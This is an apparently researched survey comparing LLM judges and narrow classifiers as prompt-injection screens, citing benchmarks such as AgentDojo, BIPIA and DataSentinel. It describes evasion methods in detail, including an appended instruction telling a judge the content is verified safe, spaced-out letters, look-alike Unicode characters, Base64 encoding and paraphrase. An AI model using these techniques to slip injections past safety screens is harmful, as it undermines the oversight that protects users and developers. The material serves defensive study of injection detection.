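The table shows that GPT-4.1 missed about one in 770 attacks as a judge, although more than half succeeded against it as an agent. This gap bears on Lakera's objection that a judge has the same weaknesses as the model it guards. It seems to matter a great deal that the judge only has to classify what it reads, while the agent has to act on it.

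A newer benchmark of web pages shows a similar but weaker pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) had fifteen models carry out tasks on pages with injections and, separately, classify the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the separate test. A second copy of the agent's own model, used as a judge, would therefore have caught about three quarters of the attacks that worked on the agent. The strong detectors in that benchmark also rejected many harmless pages.

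PromptArmor's error rates depend heavily on the size of the judge. Shi and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models, with and without written reasoning. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.57% of harmless outputs without reasoning and missed 75.71% of attacks with it. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.59% of attacks without reasoning and 15.78% with it. The 32-billion-parameter model had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, with or without reasoning. Protect AI had said that larger models gain a meaningful advantage only above 70 billion parameters, but that estimate looks too high, at least on AgentDojo.

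A model may also score well on a public benchmark because it has memorized the samples. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each AgentDojo sample and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% matched closely. They also used an automated tool to refine attacks against the protected agent, and 0.34% of those attacks succeeded. However, the same attacks succeeded only 36.99% of the time against an agent with no screen, compared with 70.48% for attacks refined without a screen. Refining the attacks to get past the judge seems to have made them much weaker, and a better attacker might be able to avoid this.

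A more basic problem is that AgentDojo hardly tests Shi and colleagues' argument from context, that a judge can use the user's task to spot an instruction that doesn't belong. As Jia and colleagues point out, AgentDojo contains text without instructions and instructions that conflict with the user's task, but few instructions that serve the task. A judge could do well on it by flagging every instruction it found. PromptArmor's low false-positive rate is good evidence that capable models can find an injection in a tool output, but we can infer little from it about how they would handle the caterer's email.

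### Rewriting the prompt instead of retraining

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting the judge's prompt in a small experiment. GPT-3.5 could not explain what prompt injection was, so they added a definition written by GPT-4.1 to the judge's instructions. The miss rate fell from 60.24% to 15.74% with no new training data, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11.24%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack dropped from 70.07% to 51.35%. A developer can make such a change in minutes, but deploying it without rerunning the whole test set would be rash. They also found that newer models performed equally well with different prompts, which makes these models safer to adjust but suggests that rewording helps them less.

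A judge can also benefit from a better model without any changes to the screen itself. When a provider releases one, the developer can switch to it and keep the prompt, whereas updating a narrow classifier requires collecting data and training a new version. Protect AI responds that small models are cheap enough to retrain often. This works if the developer has examples of the new attack, but there may be only one or two on the first day.

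Some models specialise in applying written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning. OpenAI contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. If the policy changes, the developer of a classifier has to relabel examples and train again, while a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard edits the policy. For instance, a team that builds writing assistants could add a sentence that permits suggestions from the grammar tool.

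These models have been fine-tuned, like a narrow classifier, but they belong with the judges because they still take their criteria from text they read when screening. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the test results. In the main test, the model had to apply several policies to one text and counted as correct only if it got every label right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, against 32.5% for the general model it was built from. It was clearly better at applying policies, but the policies concerned content moderation, so the results do not show how well the models detect prompt injection.

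OpenAI has found, however, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it says a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. Instructions in the text the models read can also influence them. In a chat test in which a user tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the smaller safeguard model avoided saying it 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its parent model.

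### A list of attack types, or a court

A judge's prompt can be a single question or prescribe the reasoning. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, describe a judge that Singapore's government technology agency runs for public-service chatbots. The prompt tells the model to set aside any fictional or academic framing and then classify the underlying request. An operational command such as "format the table" counts as harmless however bluntly the user phrases it, while an attempt to change the system's restrictions counts as an attack. The classification of a request about a dangerous subject depends on whether the user wants general background, help with protection or a working method.

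The model first drafts a classification, then has to argue against its own draft, and only then gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The application converts the verdict and confidence into one of six scores: 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4 for a "safe" verdict with decreasing confidence, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for an "attack" verdict with increasing confidence. A threshold of 0.5 follows the verdict, and one of 0.7 ignores low-confidence attack verdicts. Moving the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 changes nothing, so a developer has much less room for adjustment than with a score based on token probabilities. Le and colleagues built the list of categories around chat messages and conversations, so much of it concerns jailbreaks and harmful requests. A team that screens tool outputs would need different categories.

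*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) divides the reasoning among three model calls. One argues that the text is harmless, another argues that it is an injection, and a third reads both arguments and decides. Wu and Maslowski compared this method with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks in the table are 5,000 emails from a public prompt-injection contest, and the harmless texts are 330 prompts from NotInject.

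| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, court | Harmless prompts passed, single judge | Harmless prompts passed, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.68% | 73.81% | 58.48% | 73.64% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.82% | 14.88% | 90.61% | 94.55% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.42% | 25.63% | 99.09% | 99.09% |

The court raised fewer false alarms than the single judge with two of the models and as many with the third, but it was generally worse at detection. With Llama, it caught a quarter as many attacks as the single judge. On a second collection, of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, detection fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while the share of harmless prompts let through rose by about 3 points. Phi-4-mini caught more of the contest emails as a court, but fewer of the jailbreaks.

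Wu and Maslowski suggest that a single judge tends to assume a verdict before it starts to reason, while the court has to consider both possibilities. That may be right, but most of the results would look much the same if the court only had a higher threshold for calling something an attack, which a single judge could also be given. Wu and Maslowski report verdicts without scores, so there is no AUROC to distinguish the two explanations.

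Their results with a single judge also suggest that a model can understand language and still make many screening errors. Gemma flagged more than 40% of NotInject's prompts, which contain suspicious words but are harmless. Wu and Maslowski had adjusted the judge's prompt for Gemma on 19 examples and then used it unchanged for all three models, which detected between 17% and 96% of the contest emails. A developer who moves a judge to a different model may therefore have to rewrite its prompt.

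## Does a classifier that follows no instructions escape injection?

Lakera's article and *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* both state that attackers cannot inject or jailbreak a classifier as they can a chatbot. This could mean that text, such as a sentence in an email, cannot command the classifier to do a different job or return a particular verdict. It could also mean that no choice of words will make the classifier score an attack as harmless. A developer may assume both, but only the first claim follows from how a classifier works, and even that one needs some qualification.

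### Commands and errors

Yupei Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, similarly distinguish prompt injection from an older kind of attack, the adversarial example. An adversarial example makes a model give the wrong answer while still doing its own job. Small changes to a picture of a panda lead an image classifier to label it a monkey, and changes to a junk message lead a spam filter to label it "non-spam". A prompt injection can give the model a different job, so that an assistant asked to summarise a web page sends the user to the attacker's site instead. Injections also often contain an instruction, whereas adversarial examples usually contain only altered data.

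A narrow classifier is a trained function f that gives a text x a score between 0 and 1. The screen flags the text if f(x) is at or above a threshold t. The labels, weights and softmax step are fixed before the attacker writes x, so x can change only the score. A sentence asking for a French translation cannot make Prompt Guard translate anything, because the model outputs only scores.

A judge computes g(s, x), where s is the developer's instructions. Since s and x reach the judge as one sequence of tokens, x may contain instructions of its own. Suppose x is a document d followed by an instruction s′ that tells the judge what to answer. The developer wants the judge to apply s to all of x and treat s′ as evidence of an attack. The judge may instead apply s′ to d, or do something in between.

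This notation slightly exaggerates the difference. Once the developer fixes s, the judge is also a fixed function of x, and if the application uses only the probability of "Yes", the judge's output has the same range as the classifier's. The real difference is in training. Chatbot training rewards a language model for changing its output to follow whatever instructions its input contains, while Prompt Guard's training rewarded only correct labels. The claim that text cannot command a classifier therefore depends on what the model learned and what it can output, and the label "encoder-only" is only a rough guide to both.

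The form of f gives no support to the claim that text cannot make a classifier err. Changing the words of x can change f(x), and an attacker needs only one version x′ for which

f(x′) < t

and which the guarded model still obeys. Nothing about a fixed function rules out such a version. Biswas got nearly all of a set of injections past Prompt Guard 2 by having a language model reword them, though many of the reworded attacks no longer worked on the model behind it.

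A classifier can even learn behavior that looks like following instructions. Suppose that the harmless emails in its training data often ended with a line from a virus scanner reporting no threats, and that the attacks never did. Training would then lower the score of any email with that line, so an attacker could copy the line to get a lower score, as if the classifier had accepted the scanner's report. But the attacker would first have to discover this association. With a judge, the attacker can simply describe the desired verdict, and the model may return it because of its general ability to follow instructions.

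### Biswas's test of a judge-directed instruction

Biswas tested this directly on about 210 attacks. These were evidently his 60 BIPIA injections with harmful content and 150 that alter the model's output, because the original miss rates match those of the two sets combined. He added a short instruction to each attack, telling the classifier that the content was verified as safe and that it should answer "No". He then scored every text again, keeping each screen at the threshold he had set on ordinary harmless prompts.

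The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, and the two classifiers were controls. In the table, an attack is newly missed if the screen caught it in its original form but missed it with the instruction added, and newly caught if the reverse happened.

| Screen | Newly caught | Newly missed | Miss rate, original text | Miss rate, with instruction | Mean score, original text | Mean score, with instruction |
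|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 108 | 0 | 55.7% | 4.3% | 0.029 | 0.353 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 104 | 0 | 68.1% | 18.6% | 0.176 | 0.666 |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 31 | 70.8% | 80.9% | 0.049 | 0.017 |

The judge's miss rate rose by ten percentage points, which understates the effect. The judge had caught only about 61 of the attacks before, partly because of its threshold, and one added instruction got 31 of those, about half, past it. The judge also caught ten attacks it had previously missed, which suggests that the instruction sometimes gave the attack away, as it should.

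The judge's result is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 41 changed verdicts had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 31 to 10 would occur about once in 700 trials. This calculation treats the texts as independent, which is not quite right because BIPIA inserts the same attack strings into many documents.

Both classifiers moved the other way, and neither missed any attack it had previously caught. Biswas argues that they were reacting to vocabulary rather than showing robustness, since the added text is full of commands and words common in injections. He thinks the same reliance on vocabulary makes them miss injections phrased in ordinary language, a weakness he examines in separate experiments on wording.

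His explanation fits the numbers, but testing one instruction isn't enough to establish it. A useful control would be to add the opposite instruction, telling the screen to answer "Yes". A judge that follows instructions should then give a higher score, whereas a classifier that reacts to vocabulary should give a higher score with either instruction. Adding the original instruction to harmless documents would also show how much of the increase is related to the attack already in the text.

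Whatever the cause, a screen is right to flag an email that contains instructions to the screen. But an attacker who knows that the screen is Prompt Guard 2 will leave those instructions out, and the miss rate will then be the original 55.7%, not 4.3%. The drop therefore shows that this instruction backfires against these classifiers, but it is very limited evidence of how often an attacker can get past them by other means.

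The size of the drop also depends on a very strict threshold, which was 0.004 for Prompt Guard 2. With the instruction added, the attacks scored 0.353 on average. With that average, at most about 71% of them (0.353 / 0.5) could reach the default threshold of 0.5, so Prompt Guard 2 would still have missed at least 29% at that setting.

All this comes from one author, Biswas, who tried one instruction on one small judge running at reduced numerical precision. He calls the comparison exploratory because he had not planned it before seeing his main results, and says it needs replication on other detectors and datasets. A larger judge might follow such an instruction less often, and a different instruction might work better on this one. The result may not carry over to a judge that reasons in writing first, because Biswas took the verdict from token probabilities. The result shows that an instruction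 addressed to the judge can work, but we can't use the figure of 31 attacks to estimate how well one would work on a judge such as GPT-4.1.

### The worst that each kind of screen can do

The worst outcome for a classifier is a wrong score, which is still a number that the application is built to handle. If the score is too low, the attack reaches the guarded model, as it would have without a screen. If it is too high, the application drops a harmless text or stops the task, which some attackers may want. For example, a rival who can edit a shared document could add suspicious phrases so that the assistant refuses to process it.

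A judge's wrong verdict has the same two effects, and possibly others, depending on what the developer lets the judge write and do. OpenAI's Guardrails check, for example, can write out its evidence for debugging. If another model later reads that log, attacker-influenced text reaches that model unscreened. Injections can also make a model reproduce its own instructions, and Liu and colleagues test an attack of this kind. A judge's instructions may contain the user's request as well as the screening criteria, so such an attack could expose both to anyone who can read the judge's output.

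PromptArmor's judge chooses which text to delete, so an attacker who managed to steer it might cause the program to remove a harmless sentence, such as the deadline in a contract, and pass the rest on to the agent. A judge with its own tools, such as one that can open a link before deciding whether an email is safe, is riskier still because it is in effect a second agent reading untrusted text. It would need protecting like the first agent.

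A person can read a judge's explanation to check for tampering, but explanations can be unreliable even without an attack. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes a test of FlowJudge, a small judge that writes an explanation with each score. FlowJudge scored the same function call three times, giving it 1, 2 and 1 when it deserved the top score of 2. In the first run, FlowJudge wrote that the call met all three criteria but marked it down for missing details. In the third, it wrote that the call failed one criterion. Over the whole test, the agreement between pairs of runs was 0.26 or 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. FlowJudge's makers had not designed it to check function calls, so better judges may well be more consistent. Still, an odd explanation is weak evidence of an attack if the judge also writes odd explanations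 without one.

### What reading only "Yes" and "No" removes

Most of these extra risks disappear if the judge never writes anything and the application uses only its first-token probabilities. The judge then produces no explanation to leak, no tool call to carry out, and no sentence in which a keyword search might find the wrong word. The worst outcome is a wrong number between 0 and 1, as with a classifier.

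The text can still steer the judge, because both probabilities depend on the whole input. The invented email from earlier had a "Yes" probability of 0.03 and a "No" probability of 0.60, for a score of 0.048. A screen with a threshold of 0.03 would flag it. Suppose an added instruction changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.75. The score falls to 0.01 / 0.76, or about 0.013, and the email passes, even though the judge has generated no text. Biswas computed his judge's scores this way, so the 31 newly missed attacks got past a judge that could output only a score.

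The calculation can also hide the fact that a judge is no longer doing its task. If an instruction makes the model likely to start a translation, "Yes" might have a probability of 0.002 and "No" 0.008. The score is then 0.2, which looks like an ordinary, fairly low result, even though 99% of the probability has gone to other tokens. A developer can guard against this by flagging the text if the two probabilities have an unusually low sum. That would catch a judge that is about to do something else, but not one that an instruction has caused to answer "No".

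Reading the first token also means giving up written reasoning, which some judges rely on, such as the one Le and colleagues describe. A compromise is to let such a judge write its reasoning, then discard everything except the verdict so that no other model reads the rest. This limits the damage if an attacker influences the reasoning, but the verdict may still change.

### Designs between the two kinds

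Screens differ in where their criteria come from (training or text supplied at run time) and in what they can output (only a score, or written text as well). Several designs fall between the typical classifier and the judge that explains its decisions.

| Design | Source of the criteria | Input besides the screened text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Training | None | Score |
| Sheltron | Training | Type of source; possibly the user's request | Score |
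| Prismor | Training | Chat template | Verdict from a generative model |
| Jev | Questions in text | Questions and permitted answers | Choice, score or probability |
| Judge, first token only | Prompt | Instructions, often the user's request | Score |
| Judge with written verdict | Prompt | Instructions, often the user's request | Free text |

Prismor is a 1.5-billion-parameter generative model that its makers fine-tuned on two collections of prompt injections. Like Prompt Guard, it has learned a fixed task, but it began as a model that could write and follow instructions. Fine-tuning probably weakens its tendency to obey other instructions, though we have no reason to assume it removes that tendency. Liu tested Prismor on standard attacks aimed at agents, so his results don't show whether text can steer Prismor itself.

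Liu found a small problem that a classifier without a prompt cannot have. The method in Prismor's documentation cuts the entire chat prompt off at 512 tokens. If the email is long, this removes the marker at the end of the prompt that tells the model to begin its answer, so the length of the untrusted text changes the prompt itself. Liu avoided this by shortening only the email.

Sheltron, an encoder with 68 million parameters, takes a label for the type of source along with the text. When Liu changed only the label on harmless outputs, from "other" to tool result, Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. An attacker who could change the label could therefore strongly influence the score. However, the application sets the label, which is safe as long as nothing in the screened text can be mistaken for it.

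Sheltron can also take the user's request in a separate segment, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. The classifier can compare the text with the request, but the request can't give it a new task. On Liu's main AgentDojo test, adding the request raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered detection at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Liu suggests that the model may not have learned to handle this input. A classifier that receives the request separately still resists commands, but it has to learn to use the request, as the one by Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik did.

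OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a judge model, but Jev is harder to categorize. TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026. An application sends it data and one or more questions. PromptQL, which has integrated the model, says in *What Is Jev AI?* that each answer can be a choice from the developer's list, a score on the developer's scale, or the probability of "yes". Jev cannot write text. According to Thoughtworks' *How Jev can help improve the efficiency of RAG pipelines*, limiting the answers this way helps programmers because the application never receives an answer its code does not expect. Other companies have released similar models, and Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* calls the whole group "Jev-class".

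Like a classifier, Jev can output only permitted answers, but it takes its criteria from text, as a judge model does. A developer could ask it whether a tool output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not request, and later change the question without retraining. Even with its answers restricted, it may choose among them by the wrong criteria. *Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026), an article from Datadog's security researchers, reports that fake classification policies can steer Jev's decisions and get past a check on risky tool calls in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents.

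Jev can also make mistakes when the data contains no commands. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports TypeSafe's own warning that Jev's answers drift as irrelevant material builds up in the data. The article also describes an engineer's test on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent. The application acted on Jev's answer only if Jev's probability for either answer was at least 0.90. About 454 cases (41.1%) met this threshold, and Jev answered all of them correctly. The other 58.9% would have needed another check. Such a threshold helps against ordinary errors, but it would protect against a steered answer only if steering left the model unsure, which the test was not designed to measure.

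### DataSentinel: obedience as the signal

DataSentinel, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, relies on the screening model obeying the text it screens, which the discussion so far has treated as a weakness. It builds on an earlier method called known-answer detection, which *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found to be the most effective of the detectors then available. In that comparison, simply asking a language model whether a text contained an injection missed very few attacks but flagged a great many harmless texts.

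Known-answer detection works as follows. The application picks a random string, the secret key, and instructs a separate detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the email. If the email is harmless, the model should output the key. If the email contains an injection and the model obeys it, the model does something else and the key is missing. With s for the instruction, k for the key and g for the detection model, the rule is

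flag x if k does not appear in g(s, x)

A detection model without tools can safely obey an injection, because the application only searches the model's output for the key and then discards the output.

With this method, a model good at ignoring injections makes a poor detector, because it outputs the key even when the email contains an attack, and the email passes. In the 2023 comparison, the attacks that escaped detection were those that had failed to override the instruction about the key. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detection model to make it more vulnerable to injection.

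Their training uses the cross-entropy penalty from earlier, here written ℓ and applied to the key. The model should give the key a high probability on clean texts and a low one on texts with injections, so training minimises

−(average ℓ on injected texts) + β × (average ℓ on clean texts)

where β sets how much weight the clean texts receive. Because the first term has a minus sign, training raises the penalty on injected texts and makes the model less likely to output the key.

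In each round of training, a simulated attacker adjusts the injected texts so that the detection model outputs the key while the guarded model still carries out the injected task. The detection model then trains on the adjusted texts. This is the game in the paper's subtitle, *A Game-Theoretic Detection of Prompt Injection Attacks*. The simulated attacker has an advantage because it knows the key, while a real attacker would have to guess seven random characters.

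Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 35,700 injected texts made with nine existing attacks. Its false-positive rate was close to zero throughout, and it missed close to none of the texts from several attacks and at most 7% from the others. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model had false-positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of the attacks that used automated optimisation. The detector also did well against three adaptive attacks, as long as the injected task differed from the application's own.

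Suppose the application is itself a spam filter, and an attacker wants it to label a junk message "non-spam". The attacker can write an adversarial example that contains no instruction, so the detection model has nothing to obey. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel is less effective in this case. A detector that relies on a model obeying instructions can recognise a command, but it has no special advantage against text that only causes an error.

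Obedience also does not distinguish a harmful instruction from a useful one. DataSentinel does not receive the user's request, so it cannot determine whether the caterer's sentence about the guest list is part of the job. The clean texts in its tests came from standard language datasets, including text messages, sentence pairs and news text, which probably contain few instructions that a user would want an assistant to follow. Its false-positive rate could be higher on work email. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also describes a structural vulnerability in known-answer detection, DataSentinel's basic design, that fine-tuning and adversarial training cannot easily fix.

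## Character spacing, encoding and paraphrase

An attacker who cannot give a classifier orders can still try to evade it by altering the attack, but the altered text must keep enough meaning for the guarded model to act on it. Evasion therefore depends on differences in what the two models can read or what they respond to. Some changes affect only the characters, and a developer can undo most of these before scoring the text. Encoding the attack or translating it into another language is harder to counter, and no cleaning step can reverse a paraphrase.

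### Why spaces inside words confuse a classifier

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary in which common words have their own entries, and it builds rarer words from fragments. "Calendar" is normally a single token, while "c a l e n d a r" becomes eight tokens, one per letter. A person reads the same word either way, but the classifier looks up the embedding of each letter instead of the embedding of "calendar".

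Fine-tuning usually changes those rows little, because a training example updates only the rows for tokens that occur in it, and attack examples consist mainly of ordinary words. Training therefore ties the attack label to the tokens for those words and to the patterns they form in later layers. The later layers could in principle reassemble single letters into a word, but only if the model had been trained on enough spelled-out words to learn how. Look-alike letters from other alphabets cause a similar problem. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) explains that, for a detector of AI-written text, these letters turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones that the detector's learned statistics do not cover.

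Character spacing also makes text take up more of the classifier's window. A 300-word email fits in one 512-token segment, but with a space after every letter it has about 1,400 tokens and needs three.

On 29 July 2024, the security company Robust Intelligence reported that the first Prompt Guard failed on text with spaces between the characters, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024). ChannelE2E's *Study shows Meta AI safety system easily compromised* reports that the researchers found signs that fine-tuning had little effect on single letters of the English alphabet, which fits the explanation above.

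### Meta's repair, and the tests of it

An early fix for the first Prompt Guard changed the input text rather than the model. DragonHPC's software library still includes it, and the documentation page *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* describes a function that removes "spaces that break apart larger tokens" before scoring. "C a l e n d a r" becomes "calendar", while "team lunch" keeps its space because that space separates two words. Sometimes the function has to guess, since "t o g e t h e r" could be "together" or "to get her" and the spacing doesn't show which. A wrong guess matters little for a screen that only needs a score, because the result still consists of familiar words.

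A separate cleaning function protects only developers who call it. In version 2, Meta changed the tokenizer itself to resist fragmented tokens and inserted spaces. Meta's sample code loads the tokenizer along with the model, so developers who follow it should get the change without an extra step.

Meta's model card gives no detection rate on spaced text for either version, so it is harder to tell how well the change works. The large rise in detection between the versions is not clear evidence, because Meta attributes it to the new training penalty.

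Independent testing has not measured how well Meta's attempt to fix the failure on words with inserted spaces worked. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, Protect AI's classifier and five other detectors on a shared set of texts, with every threshold fixed beforehand. One part of the benchmark contains attacks altered with digits in place of letters, look-alike letters and invisible characters, but none with spaces inserted into words. Security researchers have reported that some changes of form can still lead Prompt Guard 2 to misclassify an attack. It seems safest to assume that Meta reduced the problem by an unknown amount.

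Shire and Kim also count an altered attack as successful if it gets past the detector, whether or not it would still work on the model the detector protects. This is a reasonable way to test a detector by itself, but it can overstate the danger if the alteration weakens the attack.

### What cleaning the text can undo

Normalization means converting a text to a standard form before scoring it. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many characters that look alike and some that are invisible. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" have different numbers, so "calendar" with a Cyrillic "а" is a different string from the ordinary word, and the tokenizer splits it differently. NFKC, one of several standard forms defined by Unicode, replaces variants of a character, such as the extra-wide letters used in East Asian typesetting, with the plain version. It does not change the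 Cyrillic "а", because that is a letter of another alphabet.

A cleaning routine therefore needs several steps. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text from the same family of encoders as Prompt Guard, lists five, in this order:

1. Replace look-alike letters, using a table of known pairs.
2. Convert typographic quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain ones.
3. Separate accents from their letters and remove them.
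4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space.

The routine is fast, always gives the same result for the same text, and changes nothing further if run again. The fifth step does not repair "c a l e n d a r" because the text contains only single spaces. A developer who relies on such a standard routine still needs something like Meta's repair for spaces inside words.

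Cleaning works very well on the changes it covers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a three-step cleaning routine on detectors of AI-written text. After invisible characters were inserted, a document shared no three-character sequences with the original. Cleaning raised the similarity to 0.999 (1 is identical) and restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. Every detector then returned to its normal performance with its threshold unchanged.

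That result should carry over to injection screens, although none were tested. A classifier gives identical texts identical scores, so once cleaning has restored a text exactly, the score is the same as before the attack, whatever the classifier was trained to find. *Attacking Only Half the Data* sensibly concludes that published evasion rates for invisible and look-alike characters measure whether anyone cleaned the text and reveal little about the detector. Cleaning helps a judge in the same way, since it happens before either kind of screen receives the text.

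*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages that an application retrieves, includes normalization among its baseline defences. Normalization added less than 0.5% to the application's response time, but it can miss look-alike characters in passages marked as code, where the formatting preserves them.

Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Removing accents turns "résumé" into "resume", which is harmless enough in English. But in Hindi and Thai, some vowels are marks attached to a consonant, so the same step can delete parts of words. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one would scramble an ordinary Russian email. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, and anyone using it for those two would need a cleaning routine that removes less than one written for English. Passing the cleaned text only to the screen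 keeps the original intact for the guarded model, but the two models then receive different texts.

Developers can also train a screen on altered text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning the training data interferes with this, because it removes the altered examples the classifier would learn from. Its final version trains on raw text and cleans only at scoring time. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small generative model trained to recognise altered injections and jailbreaks. It was trained on eight kinds of alteration and tested on eight, five of which were the same. The three new ones were converting the text to lower case, converting it to capitals and rewriting it informally. A good result on that test would show that the model had learned the alterations it was trained on, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can handle new ones, because the two changes of case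 are very mild.

### When the guarded model can read what the screen cannot

Base64 is a common way of writing data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. In Base64, "lunch" becomes "bHVuY2g=". A small encoder receives this as a few meaningless fragments that it cannot decode, while a large language model may recognise the format and recover the word. Any code or language that the guarded model knows and the screen does not creates the same risk, but text that neither can read does no harm.

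*SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies prompt-injection attacks, describes a gap between what defences inspect and what the guarded model can read. Detectors often handle only plain text, most of it English, and their training includes few encoded or reworded attacks. The guarded model can decode, translate or directly understand such text. The gap may also widen even if attackers do nothing new, because a developer may upgrade the guarded model and keep the old screen, and the upgraded model may then read texts that the screen cannot.

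Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model covers eight languages (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), whereas a large general model can usually follow many more. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model has even narrower coverage because it starts from an English encoder.

A more capable judge should close part of the gap, because general language models can cope with very damaged text. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on text in which nearly every word had its letters shuffled, and on text with several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. Many of the models still performed notably well, even on text a person could hardly read. A judge built on the same model as the agent could presumably make out most of what the agent can, but a much smaller judge, chosen to keep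 costs down, might not.

A judge as capable as the agent may still have less opportunity to decode a passage. If the application reads only the probabilities of the judge's first token, the judge must decode the passage in one pass through the network. An agent can write out the decoded text piece by piece or run a program that decodes it. Letting the judge reason in writing would reduce this difference, but would add delay and the risks that come with free text. A judge that decodes a passage is also exposed to any instructions in it that target the judge.

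A judge can find a passage suspicious without decoding it, because an unexplained block of encoded text in a restaurant review is odd whatever it means. But web pages contain encoded images, emails contain long tracking links, and tool outputs are full of identifiers, so a screen that flagged every unreadable string would stop a lot of harmless work. A developer can instead decode common formats such as Base64 before screening and score both the original and the decoded text, though no list of decoders can cover every language or a newly invented code.

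### Requests to encode the answer

BIPIA, one of the four test sets introduced earlier, has categories named Base Encoding, Substitution Ciphers, Reverse Text, Emoji Substitution and Language Translation. These names describe the form of the answer the injected instructions request. The instructions themselves are in readable text, like a line in a lunch invitation that asks for the reply in emoji, so a screen doesn't have to decode them.

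Biswas uses 150 such injections, 30 per category, as examples of attacks that change the model's behaviour without adding harmful content. To test whether they worked, he asked a small language model to summarise each document, then checked whether the summary contained decodable Base64, an emoji or a language other than English. For reversed text and ciphers, a second language model judged whether the injection had worked. Emoji requests succeeded every time on both models he tried, while requests for Base64 or a translation succeeded between a third and a half of the time.

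Prompt Guard 2's larger model missed 69.3% of the 150 injections at Biswas's threshold. The injections it missed were in plain words, although the category names could suggest encoded text. The classifier gave them low scores because of their wording, so a decoder would not help.

### Does the wording matter, or the placement?

A request to answer in emoji is legitimate if the user types it but an injection if it appears in an email. A screen for indirect injection should therefore detect when an instruction appears in a document. To test whether classifiers do this, Biswas used instructions with harmful content, such as a scam, and harmless ones meant to change the assistant's behaviour. He scored each instruction once by itself and once inside a document, using the same set of documents throughout. The table gives the average attack probability.

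| Classifier | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored harmful wording far higher than harmless wording, both alone and inside a document, and placement made little difference to its scores. This is a little surprising, since Meta defines an attack as an attempt to override instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. Placement affected the scores of Protect AI's classifier, but in the wrong direction. It scored a harmless-sounding instruction 0.523 alone, where the instruction could be an ordinary user request, and 0.070 inside a document, where it was an injection.

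Biswas concludes that the classifiers respond to harmful content and fail to recognise the structure of an injection. The table generally supports this, with two caveats. He describes the scores for harmlessly worded injections in a document as near zero, but his thresholds are so low that the classifiers must still have caught some of them. The average score was 0.005 for Prompt Guard 2, above its threshold of 0.004, and 0.070 for Protect AI, above its threshold of 0.028. The harmful and harmless instructions also asked for different things, so they may have differed in tone or length as well as in harmfulness. A stricter test would pair instructions that differ in one word.

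Placing an instruction inside a document also makes the text longer, which might have caused the drop in Protect AI's scores. To check this, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding of the same length. At 600 characters, Protect AI's classifier gave the instruction an average score of 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero in both cases.

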